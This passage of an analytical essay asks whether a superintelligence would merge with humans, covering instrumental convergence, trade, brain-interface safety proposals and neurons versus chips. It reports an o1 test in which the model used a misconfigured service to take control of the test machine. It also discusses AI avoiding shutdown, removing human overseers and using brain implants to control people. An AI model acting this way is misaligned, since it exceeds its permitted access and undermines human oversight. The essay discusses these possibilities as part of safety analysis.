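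Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some means are useful for almost any goal. Whatever its goal, an AI is usually more likely to achieve it if it continues to exist, keeps that goal, becomes more intelligent, improves its technology and acquires resources. For example, an AI that calculates pi would have a reason to avoid being switched off even if it didn't value its existence for its own sake, because it couldn't calculate more digits afterward.

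An AI that wants to keep its present goals has a reason to avoid deep integration with humans. If its goal were to calculate pi, joining with a human who wants friends, sleep and higher pay might leave the combined system spending less time on pi. The AI would have the same worry that Schneider has about human customers, that the merged system might not care about the same things.

An AI that wanted to become more intelligent could have a reason to merge with humans if a human brain were the best improvement available. But Bostrom notes that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may not need much knowledge of its own. An AI that valued what people know could consult them without merging with them.

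Together, the two theses imply that an AI has reason to merge with humans only if no other use of its time and resources would serve its goals better, unless it values people or union with them for their own sake.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun doubt that an AI would seek dominance. In *Scientific American*'s "Don't Fear the Terminator", they argue that people associate intelligence with dominance because the two went together in primate evolution. Female Asian elephants are also very intelligent, yet they live in close groups without a clear hierarchy. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI did not evolve that way, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

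Zador and LeCun agree with Bostrom that intelligence does not supply goals, but they disagree with him about whether an AI needs an instinct in order to protect itself or gain power. Bostrom thinks a goal and some foresight are enough, and a small incident from 2024 supports his view. OpenAI's testers asked its o1 model to break into a program and retrieve a piece of text, but the program failed to start. The model searched the network, found a misconfigured service that let it start programs on the machine running the test, and restarted the target with a command to print the text. Yudkowsky discusses the case in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Nobody had given the model an urge to control computers, but it took control of one because that helped with its task, though this is a long way from resisting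 a shutdown.

Whether Zador and LeCun or Bostrom are right makes little difference to the prospects for merging. If Zador and LeCun are right, an AI would not seek a merger but would go along with one that people wanted, and how many people wanted one would depend on the first four premises. If Bostrom is right, an AI would want whatever was useful to it, so its interest in merging would depend on what people could offer it.

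### Human hands

A superintelligence that ran on computers would at first need people to move things, build things and repair its machines. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, already hire people for such work. RentAHuman, a website where agents can post paid jobs, opened in early February 2026. By the middle of that month it had more than 11,000 advertisements, according to Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*, including ones for counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour and playing exhibition badminton for $100. One agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver more beer when supplies ran low.

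The business is still more of a curiosity than a labour market. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter's two days on the site, which earned them nothing. In *Hire a human*, Pérez Colomé (2026) called the site's success in October symbolic for now. The article's photograph shows someone in Budapest holding a sign that says an AI hired them for the job. RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people for hire, about seventy for every job that Semafor counted in February. The two figures come from different dates, but it seems that an AI that needs a person for physical work will have plenty of applicants.

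The AI agent that needed beer described the errand and paid for it. A link to the courier's brain would have required surgery and would not have brought the beer any sooner. This example counts against the view that an AI would merge with people in order to act in the physical world.

The founders of RentAHuman expect AI to create more work for humans. But according to its profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator, the company also uses the site to collect data for robotics companies, so some of the people it hires may be helping to train robots to replace them.

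In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines connecting today's best robots to a data centre where superintelligences control their movements as they weld, screw and build. Whoever did this first would gain a great economic and military advantage, so there would be enormous pressure to try it. Human hands will probably be useful to AI for some years, but it would be strange for an AI to merge permanently with humans just because it was short of robots for a while.

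Even during the shortage, an AI could guide people through skilled manual work without an implant. Kokotajlo describes a possible intermediate stage in which superintelligences coach unskilled workers through construction tasks over the phone.

### Human knowledge

People know many things that nobody has written down, such as which lanes in a village flood first or how a nurse can tell that a patient is about to get worse. In *Closer to One*, amelia (2025) argues that it would be in a superintelligence's interest to help people digitise their minds and then merge with them. It would gain their memories and truly understand them, instead of guessing from what they chose to disclose.

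An AI could learn most of what the villager and the nurse know by asking them, paying them or watching them work. It might have to read the brain itself to get memories that are too private or too hard to put into words, but it could do that without joining with the person. If it could copy a person's memories into a computer, as amelia's plan requires, it could consult the copy as often as it liked without giving the person a say in its decisions.

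An advanced AI would need a use for humans to have a reason to join with them. Bostrom points out that information has no instrumental value if it will never affect a decision. An AI whose goal was to compute digits of pi might study human psychology closely while people could still help it or switch it off, and stop once they could do neither.

amelia adds that evolution has proceeded by merging as well as by conquest. Complex cells, for instance, arose when one simple cell took in another. The usual account is that the newcomer could release far more energy from food than its host could, which is the sort of contribution that makes joining worthwhile. In time it lost most of its genes and could no longer live outside. amelia's other example is the Neanderthals, between 20 and 40 per cent of whose genome survives in small pieces scattered among living people. Survival of that kind does not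 require any individual to merge. AI arguably carries something similar from humanity already, because its developers trained it on what people wrote.

### Legal standing and trust

An AI generally cannot own a house, sign a contract or sue anyone in its own name. It can hire somebody who can, or work through a company that has human directors. Either arrangement would be worth paying for as long as courts had power over the AI and the law stayed as it is.

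Joining with a human might give an AI legal protection that hiring one would not. If the law counted the merged being as a human, it might have a right to life, and switching it off might be a crime. An AI with almost any goal would value that protection. But a court could still order the disconnection of the servers outside the head, which would do most of the thinking. Copies hidden on computers in several countries would protect the AI better than one human body, which is easy to find and rarely lasts more than ninety years.

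People may also believe another person when they would not believe a machine. An AI could pay human spokespeople, but they might not be enough if the public wanted to know what the AI itself was planning. Bostrom discusses a similar case as an exception to his claim that agents protect their goals. An agent whose partners do not trust it will miss out on good deals, so it might adopt keeping its promises as a new final goal and let others verify the change. A merger could be a similar pledge, because an AI that gave a human a real share in its decisions would show that it did not intend to act against people.

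The pledge works only if outsiders can tell that the human part still has a say, and they would have trouble telling, just as they would with a judge who had an AI in their head. Other pledges would demand less. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes training AI systems to be very averse to risk, paying them for their work and building institutions through which people can make credible contracts with them. The two sides to a contract remain separate, so each can check whether the other has kept it.

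### Variety of thought

Another suggestion is that a superintelligence would want people around because they think differently from it. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply that a superintelligence that wanted varied advice could design many AI minds that differed from one another far more than people do. Bostrom supports this by pointing out that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem about as different as two people can be, had nearly identical brains, made of the same kinds of cells in the same layers.

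Designing minds that differ in useful ways may be harder than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, since systems trained on similar data may make similar mistakes. A human opinion could therefore be worth having for a while. But advisers are most useful when they think independently, and a human mind that merged with the AI would probably become more like it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that being useful would not be enough to make the AI treat people well. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, they imagine an AI that loves symmetry. It might not cherish people, even though they are roughly symmetrical, because it could make far more symmetrical objects from the same atoms. Even if it insisted on humans, it could clone the most symmetrical one and store the copies using few resources. People find chickens useful for their eggs, so they bred chickens that lay faster and kept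 them in miserable conditions.

The same could happen if an AI discovered that it needed something only human brains could do. It might grow the necessary tissue, or keep a few suitable brains alive, without giving their owners any part in its plans. An AI could therefore need human brains without wanting the partnership that people who hope to merge have in mind.

### Trade and the working horse

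Economists have a well-known argument that the weaker party always has something to offer. Yudkowsky illustrates it in the MIRI essay with two imaginary countries. Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. Freedonia is faster at both, but in the time it takes to make 10 hot dogs it could make 22.5 buns, while Sylvania could make 15. Sylvania therefore gives up fewer buns for each hot dog, which economists call a comparative advantage.

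Suppose two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Both save time, even though Freedonia makes both goods faster. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence could gain by leaving some tasks to people, however slow they were.

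Working horses had a comparative advantage too. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* compares a horse with a tractor, using these invented figures:

| | Ploughing in a day | Or transport in a day |
|---|---|---|
| **Horse** | 1 acre | 5 ton-miles |
| **Tractor** | 5 acres | 50 ton-miles |

The horse gives up 5 ton-miles of transport for each acre it ploughs and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage at ploughing. A farmer with three acres to plough each day could use the tractor for all of them and have time left for 20 ton-miles of transport. If the horse ploughed one of the acres, the tractor would have time for 30, so the horse is worth 10 ton-miles a day. If transport earns $1 a ton-mile, the horse brings in an extra $10 a day. The farmer should therefore keep it if its upkeep costs $8 a day but not if it costs $12, even though its comparative advantage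 is the same in both cases.

Human workers have a long record of surviving new machines, but it may be a poor guide to a machine that can do almost all of their work. Horses also came through earlier changes very well. Railways destroyed the coach trade between Liverpool and Manchester, which fell from 29 daily coaches in early 1830 to one by 1833. But the trains brought so much local carrying that the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The engine that later replaced horses was good at nearly everything they did. The change was slow, and in 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, but by 1960 the number of horses in the United States had fallen 85 per cent from its peak.

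A model in the discussion below the essay estimates what would keep human wages from falling. Let h be the yearly growth in the productivity of people working with tools, r the growth in the productivity of fully automated production, and k the share of income that goes to the owners of the tools, traditionally about a third. Wages hold steady if

h = k × r.

If automated production improves by 10 per cent a year, people with tools must improve by about 3.3 per cent a year to keep wages from falling. If they improve by only 2 per cent, wages would fall by about 2 per cent a year. Introducing a brain implant, which would count as a tool here, would raise wages once, but only an implant that kept improving could stop the decline.

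*AGI will not make labor worthless* replies that people are unlikely to share the horses' fate, because people and AI are far from perfect substitutes, and because people own the AI and will spend the proceeds on things that other people can produce. Ownership is a real difference between people and horses, but it matters only while people can enforce it, and premise 5 concerns an AI that they may no longer control.

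If humans have lost control of the AI, it might have no need to trade with them. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that the theory of comparative advantage assumes neither side can take what the other has or force it to work. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* similarly argues that trade benefits people who are already protected from the AI but does not provide that protection.

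Katja Grace (2023) of the research group AI Impacts is more hopeful. She responds to the common argument that an AI wouldn't trade with humans, just as humans don't trade with ants. Grace thinks ants could do a great deal for us, such as clean the insides of pipes and chase away other insects. By her rough estimate, a million ants could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for about $5 worth of food a day, while light cleaning by people costs about $35 an hour. We don't hire the ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay, but an AI could tell us.

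Grace concedes that ants can do things people can't, and that people will eventually have no such advantage over AI. But she thinks people may have niche uses for some time, and that even an unskilled creature can offer to keep out of the way. If ants would leave a house on request, the people living there would gladly put a plate of honey in the garden for them. Humans could make a similar offer to an AI. While they can still damage its plans, the AI would have reason to give them something in return for a promise not to.

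Neither side of this dispute gives an AI a reason to merge with people. If Grace is right, an AI can get what it wants from people by making a deal with them. If people are more like the horses, they will eventually have nothing to offer that is worth their upkeep, and merging with them would be even less worthwhile than supporting them.

### Merging as a safety measure

Many people want to merge so that they will not have to rely on a bargain. Sotala and Yampolskiy list merging with machines among the more promising medium-term responses to dangerous AI, along with regulation and keeping AI confined. niplav tried to find out how merging would help with alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. Advocates of merging have left the details vague, so niplav had to work out several possible versions.

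In one version, the AI describes possible outcomes, a person rates them through an implant, and the AI works towards the highest-rated ones. In another, the person follows the AI's reasoning as it happens and objects to anything dangerous. Both might be useful, but someone at a keyboard can already rate outcomes and inspect an AI's reasoning. The implant only makes this faster. If it lets people supervise an AI twice as well, they lose the benefit as soon as the AI becomes twice as capable.

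A third version comes closer to deep integration. Engineers would remove the part of the AI most likely to go wrong, such as its long-term planning, and have a human brain do that work. The person would then contribute something they could not supply through a keyboard. But the human brain might slow down the whole system, and an AI without a human planner could outcompete it.

The remaining version gives the person the power to overrule the AI's decisions, which Musk needs because he wants the human layers of the mind to stay in charge. niplav objects on the basis of instrumental convergence. If the AI's goals differ from the person's, the person's ability to interfere makes the AI less likely to reach them. The AI therefore has a reason to get rid of the person or of the power to interfere, so the person is not really in charge.

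Deep integration requires the AI to send signals into the brain, and it might learn to use those signals to change what the person wants. The brain evolved among people who tried to manipulate one another with words, but it never had to defend itself against an attack on its neurons. A connection that could only read the brain would be safer, but it would make deep integration impossible, and the AI could still learn a lot about human psychology from it.

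This also suggests a selfish reason for an AI to want people connected. A person whose brain it controlled would provide hands, a legal identity and a familiar face, and could not quit or report it to the police. An AI that still depended on people might find that very useful. However, no existing implant comes close to allowing such control, and paying or persuading people would be much easier. A person controlled in this way would also not have merged with the AI in the sense that Musk or Altman hopes for.

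niplav concludes that merging can make an AI safe only if the AI is already aligned, or is not the kind of agent that pursues its goal as far as it can. That second condition leaves some room. Today's AI systems may not be such agents, and even one that was might tolerate a supervisor while it was too weak to remove them or gained a lot from cooperating. Better supervision during that period would be worth something. After collecting the arguments, niplav raised the estimated value of brain-interface research for AI safety by about half, but still preferred research into what goes on inside AI systems.

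### An AI that cares about people

The arguments so far have considered only whether an AI would want something from humans. Bostrom thinks that with deliberate effort people might build a superintelligence that valued human welfare, although one whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would probably be easier to build. An AI that cared about people could help them merge because they wanted to, even if it had no use for their knowledge or labor and no wish of its own to merge.

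An advanced AI could also remove many of the obstacles to merging. It might work out how each brain represents ideas, design a connection that did no damage, and charge nothing for the work. In the far future Alexander describes in Astral Codex Ten, the few rich eccentrics who merge depend on help like this, so somebody must have given the AIs a reason to provide it.

An AI with vast resources could merge with a great many people who asked, even if it cared about them only very slightly. Yudkowsky observes that Bernard Arnault, with a fortune of $170 billion, will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's light, and Yudkowsky expects that an indifferent superintelligence would not spare that light for us either. But he adds that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something if he wanted to, and the same would be true of an AI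 that wanted to grant people's requests to merge.

Horses offer a modest precedent, since affection helped protect many of them, though not all, after they stopped being useful. About 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from American farms in 1940, and only 6 per cent of them went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* attributes this at least partly to farmers' attachment to their animals, many of which they kept after buying a tractor. The share that went to slaughter rose over the following decade but stayed below half.

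An AI that cared about people might still refuse to merge with some of them. Suppose Maria asks for a merger that would make her a thousand times more intelligent, and the AI suspects that the person who woke up afterward would not be Maria. If it cared mainly about her welfare, it might refuse. If it cared mainly about respecting her choices, it would explain the risk and do as she asked. It might also ask what she hoped to gain and find that an external device, such as a better pair of glasses, would provide most of it.

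The AI also would not have to be the one that merged with Maria. It could build her an exocortex, or a smaller AI that suited her, and remain separate, as a surgeon does after fitting a cochlear implant. Maria would have merged with an AI, but not with the most powerful one. Altman wanted a merge to put humans and their strongest rival on the same team, but in this case they would be on the same team only because the AI was already kind.

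A superintelligence would probably join a merger only if it valued union with humans for its own sake. The orthogonality thesis allows for that goal just as it allows for the goal of calculating digits of pi. Bostrom mentions that people who don't yet care about children sometimes decide to have a child because they want to become someone who does. An AI might similarly want to become part of a shared mind. Developers who believe in merging could try to train an AI to want this, but nobody knows how to reliably give a superintelligence a chosen goal. Anyone who learned how could also make it care about people as they are, which would protect them without surgery.

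Premise 5 is therefore well supported for an AI that has no special concern for people, at least once it can replace what they do for it. It does not hold for every possible AI. Where it fails, the AI would help people who wanted to merge, and the number of mergers would depend on the first four premises. But this exception offers little to people who hope merging will protect them from an indifferent superintelligence, because an AI willing to merge for their sake would not be indifferent to them.

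## Whether living tissue is a good material for an AI's mind

An AI with no use for people's knowledge, labour or company might still have a use for their neurons, if neurons made a better material for a mind than chips. Premise 6 is that they do not. Neurons could be better than chips in some ways and worse in others, and a slow material might still be worth having if it used little energy or learned quickly.

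### Neurons and chips compared

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed ten advantages of digital minds over biological ones, five in hardware and five in software. The passage appears online as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. The figures in the first three rows below are Bostrom's.

| Property | Neurons | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per second | about 200 at most | about 2 billion |
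| Signal speed | up to 120 metres a second | up to 300 million metres a second |
| Largest system in which any two parts can exchange signals within 10 milliseconds | 0.11 cubic metres | 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres |
| Copying | grow and teach a new brain, which takes about 20 years | copy the files |
| Editing | drugs, surgery or training | change the program and test it |
| Backup | none | routine |
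| Lifespan | decades in a body, months in a dish | years, but the program can move to a new chip |
| Working conditions | close to 37°C, with a constant supply of oxygen and nutrients | electricity and cooling |

Chips switch ten million times as fast as neurons, but an AI does not think that much faster than a person. A neuron can combine signals from thousands of others before it fires, and a chip needs many steps to do the same. Language models usually write perhaps 20 to 100 times as fast as a good typist. Speed matters most in tasks that must be done one step at a time. Bostrom points out that a brain can do little more than a hundred steps in sequence in under a second, so it depends on many neurons working at once, which suits recognising a face but not long division.

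Bostrom's signal speed for the brain is generous, because only the fastest nerve fibres reach 120 metres a second. If a signal must go and return within 10 milliseconds, it can travel 60 centimetres each way at that speed, which limits the brain to a sphere 60 centimetres wide. That sphere would hold 0.11 cubic metres, about eighty times the volume of a human brain. Many fibres in the cortex carry signals at only a metre or two a second, and tissue with no faster fibres could be at most about a centimetre across. Light travels 1,500 kilometres in 5 milliseconds, which would allow a sphere of 1.8 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres. Bostrom's figure is a third of that volume, still slightly larger than the dwarf planet Ceres, and fits signals at about 70 per cent of the speed of light, roughly their speed in optical fibre.

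Memory is harder to compare. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, far less than a cheap smartphone. But a researcher who simulated a brain needed 10,000 terabytes to record the strength of every connection, 80 million times the estimate Bostrom cites. That estimate covers only what a person learns in a lifetime, whereas a simulation has to keep much more detail, and nobody knows how much of it the brain needs.

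Copying and editing probably matter more to an AI than speed does. An AI on chips can run on a thousand machines and test changes on a copy of itself. Bostrom imagines a billion copies updating one another every hour, so that each knows whatever any of them has learned. Neural tissue stores what it has learned in its connections, and nobody can read them all out of a living brain or write them into another. If the tissue died, its knowledge would be lost, so an AI that wanted to survive would have good reason to avoid it.

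Bostrom also says that brains tire within hours and decay over decades, while microprocessors do not. He overstates how durable microprocessors are. Data centres usually replace their chips within several years, while many people's neurons last for eighty. Chips have the advantage only because a program can be moved to new ones.

### How much energy a brain saves

A brain's greatest strength is that it runs on about 20 watts. To compare it with a chip, we need to know how much computing it does with that power. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, tried to find out by consulting more than 30 experts and comparing several methods. The report estimates how many floating-point operations per second would be enough for a computer to do everything a brain can do, given the right software. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic,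 such as multiplying two numbers.

The method Carlsmith trusts most starts from the synapses, the junctions between neurons. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross them every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not to be enough.

Physics suggests an upper limit on how much a brain can compute. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ operations a second to match the brain at under 10 per cent.

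A watt is a joule per second, so a brain that does the work of C operations a second gets

C ÷ 20

operations from each joule. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip that went into data centres in large numbers in 2025, can perform about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on roughly 1,000 watts, or 2.2 × 10¹² per joule.

| Operations a second needed to match a brain | Brain's operations per joule | Comparison with the chip |
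|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | The chip is about 4 times as efficient |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | The brain is about 20 times as efficient |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | The brain is about 2,000 times as efficient |
| 10²¹ | 5 × 10¹⁹ | The brain is about 20 million times as efficient |

The brain and the chip are equally efficient if matching the brain takes 4.4 × 10¹³ operations a second, which is inside Carlsmith's plausible range. The brain is probably more efficient than a current chip, though this is not certain. The comparison uses the chip's peak speed, which real programs seldom reach because the chip spends time waiting for data from memory. Correcting for this would favor the brain. However, Carlsmith estimates how many operations would be enough for a computer to match the brain, and better software might need fewer, which would favor the chip.

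Supporters of biological computing often claim much larger energy savings. The bioengineer Feng Guo says in Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* that silicon would need at least a million times the brain's power to match it. If that were true of the B200, matching a brain would take more than 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, hundreds of times the top of Carlsmith's plausible range. National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers* says researchers at Johns Hopkins University estimate that biocomputing could cut AI's energy use by a factor of between a million and ten billion. The higher figure would require 4 × 10²³ operations a second, which is beyond the Landauer limit if each operation erases at least one bit. Simulating a brain in great detail might take that much, as Sotala's paper on digital minds cites a range of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ for uploads.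 But an AI that already thinks well on chips doesn't need to simulate a brain.

Chips look worse when we compare the energy used for training. National Geographic puts the energy used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, at just under 1,300 megawatt-hours. A brain running on 20 watts uses 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years, about 1/370 as much. However, a company can copy a trained model, whereas every child has to learn from the beginning. If GPT-3's training energy is divided among 1,000 copies, each copy's share is about 1.3 megawatt-hours, less than the brain used. Later models are far more capable and took much more energy to train, but their developers also run many copies.

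Saving energy would also save relatively little money. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a B200 running all year uses less than $900 of electricity, while the chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. Tissue that did the same work on a twentieth of the power would save about $830 a year, minus the cost of feeding it. The saving would matter more where a power shortage was holding up new data centres.

Chips are also improving, while brains are not. Nvidia's V100 from 2017, which Carlsmith uses as his example of a chip, performed about 3 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. The B200, announced seven years later, performs six to seven times as many. At that rate, chips would close a twentyfold gap in about eleven years. They have room to improve that much, because each operation on a B200 uses more than 100 million times Landauer's minimum energy for one bit, and an operation involves many bits but not millions.

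### What living neurons have computed so far

The brain is an efficient organ that evolution has shaped for hundreds of millions of years, but researchers who compute with neurons use much simpler material, usually an organoid or a layer of cells on a chip.

The best-known experiment is DishBrain, reported in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022). Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues grew neurons from mouse embryos and from human stem cells on chips covered in electrodes, with about a million cells on each chip. They connected the cells to a version of Pong, the video game in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball.

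1. Eight electrodes told the culture where the ball was. Which electrode fired gave its position along one axis, and how often it fired, from 4 to 40 times a second, gave its position along the other.

2. The software read activity from other regions of the culture. More activity in one set moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down.

3. When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes delivered the same brief, regular pulse. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of stimulation at random places and times.

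Cells in a dish can't be told to maximise a score, as a computer program can. Kagan and colleagues relied instead on the free energy principle, a theory that neural systems act to make what happens to them more predictable. If the theory is right, the cells should change their activity to avoid the random stimulation, which they can do by hitting the ball.

In 20-minute sessions, cultures of both kinds hit the ball more times in a row after the first five minutes than during them. Chips without cells and a paddle driven by random noise did not improve. Human cells started out worse than these controls and ended up better. Cultures improved significantly only when they received both the regular and the random stimulation, and not when stimulation merely paused after a miss or when a miss had no consequence.

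These controls make it hard to dismiss the learning as an accident of the equipment, but the gains were modest. Cultures that improved during a session did not improve significantly from one day to the next, so there is little sign that they retained what they learned. Living tissue also takes time to prepare, and human neurons grown by one method did not show the synchronised bursts typical of a mature network until day 73.

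The word "sentience" in the title drew more criticism than the results. Kagan and colleagues defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Most people use it to mean having feelings, which the experiment did not test. Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues wrote in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023) that the original paper had caused a widespread negative reaction among scientists. One neuroscientist told the Science Media Centre, which collects expert comments for journalists, that the work was "super cool" but that the dishes showed simple circuit responses rather than science-fiction intelligence.

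Cortical Labs, the Melbourne company behind DishBrain, now sells a $35,000 computer called the CL1 (TechSpot, *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom*, 2026). It holds human neurons on a chip inside a life-support system that keeps them alive for up to six months. In the company's demonstration, 200,000 neurons played the shooting game Doom. Scientific American reports that their character moved clumsily and died often. The independent researcher Sean Cole had paired the neurons with a standard learning algorithm, and the combination did better than the algorithm by itself, which suggests that the cells contributed something. The result would be more impressive if the neurons also beat a small artificial network put in their place.

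In August 2026, the National University of Singapore's medical school showed guests a rack of 20 CL1s that it had set up with Cortical Labs and the data-centre company DayOne. NUS Medicine (2026) calls the rack a prototype "Biological Data Centre" and a way to expand AI with much less power. In the same announcement, Hon Weng Chong, who runs Cortical Labs, says the aim is to "uncover the use cases", and suggests drug discovery, robotics, cybersecurity and fraud detection. Cortical Labs is therefore still looking for tasks that the CL1 does better than a chip.

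According to Stan (2026), in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*, each unit draws about 25 watts. That is tiny by data-centre standards, but it doesn't show that the units are efficient without a measure of the work they do. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) noted in October that nobody had published a benchmark to support the energy claim.

As a rough comparison, a human brain has about 86 billion neurons and runs on 20 watts, while a CL1 uses slightly more power for a few hundred thousand, because its pumps, heating and electronics need power however few cells they serve. Even at 800,000 neurons per unit, the maximum according to Scientific American, matching the number in one brain would take more than 100,000 units and 2.7 megawatts. Larger machines could share the equipment among more cells and use much less power per neuron, but nobody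 has built one.

Neuron cultures on chips are limited by how their cells connect as well as by their size. A fruit fly can fly, feed and find a mate with about 140,000 neurons. Its genes guide how those neurons connect, while cells scattered on a chip connect more or less at random.

Organoids have more of the brain's structure because they grow in three dimensions. Smirnova (2023) set out a research programme called organoid intelligence, which aims to connect organoids to sensors and to one another and train them by stimulation. In 2023 Guo's group reported Brainoware, in which an organoid receives electrical signals and ordinary software interprets its response. After training, it could tell speakers apart by their voices about 78 per cent of the time, though conventional programs do this far better.

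Many researchers want organoids for medicine. Spichak, in *Biocomputing*, expects their near-term value to be in brain research and drug discovery, where living cells are useful because they show how cells react to a drug. Zimmer (2025) reported in The New York Times that 17 scientists had called for worldwide oversight of organoid research. One of them, Sergiu Pașca of Stanford, wanted the oversight to be based on what organoids are rather than on people's fears or hopes, and pointed to start-ups making big claims about organoid computers.

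### Repair and learning from few examples

A brain can recover from damage that would stop a chip. After a small stroke, surviving areas often take over some of the lost functions, but the recovery is slow and incomplete because adults replace few dead neurons. Engineers can recover from a chip failure more quickly by moving the program to a spare machine.

Learning from few examples is a better argument for tissue. In *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) compared DishBrain cultures with three standard learning algorithms at Pong. A culture played about 70 rallies in a 20-minute session, so they limited each algorithm to 70 rallies. With this little practice, the cultures outperformed the algorithms.

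The result depends on the limit of 70 rallies. A computer can simulate thousands of games while a culture plays one session, and AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go, played nearly five million games against itself in training. An AI gains little from learning slowly from few examples if practice costs almost nothing. Learning from a few examples would be valuable where practice is expensive, as when each example is a medical trial or a crashed car.

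But the algorithms in the test started with no prior training, and the most capable AI systems no longer approach new tasks that way. A language model trained on an enormous amount of text can often learn a new task from a few examples in the user's request. Even if brains keep an advantage, it may come from how they learn rather than what they are made of. An AI that discovered how brains learn could try to run the same method on chips, and might need neurons only while studying them.

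### Whether an AI would want tissue for the sake of consciousness

An AI might also want neurons because they could give it experiences. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says it would feel like a loss, perhaps a total one, if consciousness disappeared from the universe. He hopes that anything clever enough to outcompete people will be conscious, but worries that only a few kinds of useful information processing involve consciousness. He says that consciousness in humans seems closely linked to brain waves, and that AI systems have nothing like them.

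The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a stronger version of this worry, called biological naturalism, on which consciousness depends on being alive. Seth thinks people expect intelligent machines to be conscious because intelligence and consciousness go together in humans, but that one could exist without the other. A computer's program can be separated from the machine and run on another, but a brain's activity can't be separated from the brain in this way, because a neuron's signalling is bound up with how it feeds itself, repairs itself and clears its waste. Seth also argues that the brain's most basic task is to predict and control the state of the body, keeping its temperature, blood chemistry and heartbeat within the limits of survival, and that emotions and the sense of being a self grow out of that task. Just as simulating a storm doesn't make anyone wet, simulating all this on a computer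 might not make the computer feel anything.

Functionalists, who define mental states by their role, reply that a simulated calculator really does add, even though a simulated storm is not wet. They think experience is more like addition than wetness. They can also ask which part of a neuron's chemistry matters, since Chalmers's argument about gradual replacement seems to apply to any part that a chip could duplicate. Seth can answer that no chip could duplicate a living cell in every relevant way. The dispute remains open, partly because an outside observer cannot directly check whether a system has experiences.

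Even if Seth is right, neurons in a dish might not be enough for experience. A CL1 keeps its cells warm and fed, so the cells have no body to regulate. On his view, an AI that wanted experience might need something closer to an animal. *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* cites work showing that organoids can produce electrical activity similar to an EEG, but people also produce brain waves in dreamless sleep, so this activity alone does not show that organoids have experiences.

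It is also unclear why an AI without conscious experience would want it. Such an AI would not be bored or lonely, and it could not miss experience it had never had. If experience made a mind more capable, the AI would have a reason to acquire it, but a superintelligence would already have far exceeded humans without it. An AI that was conscious on chips would not need living tissue to have experience.

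The exception is an AI that valued consciousness as a final goal, perhaps because its makers did. If it doubted that silicon could feel, it might try to protect and multiply beings that certainly could, such as people and other animals, but it would not have to become one of them. It would also have to consider whether the tissue might suffer. In Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*, the law professor Hank Greely notes that 20 connected organoids could be about the size of a mouse's brain, and that mice almost certainly feel pain.

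### Growing neurons without people

Living tissue may therefore have some use for an AI. Neurons might save power, learn well from little data or be the only material that can feel. None of these would be a reason to merge with people, because an AI could get neurons without doing so.

Companies already grow human neurons outside the body. Kagan, chief scientific officer at Cortical Labs, explains in Scientific American that technicians take a small sample of blood or skin, turn some of its cells into stem cells, and use those to grow an indefinite supply of neurons. An AI that wanted human neurons would therefore need only one sample from one donor. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines superintelligence broadly enough to include one made of "cultured cortical tissue", and such a mind would not have to contain any person. Kitamura proposes attaching organoids to people's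 brains, but the goal is to help people keep up with AI. If organoids were useful to an AI, it could connect them to its own hardware.

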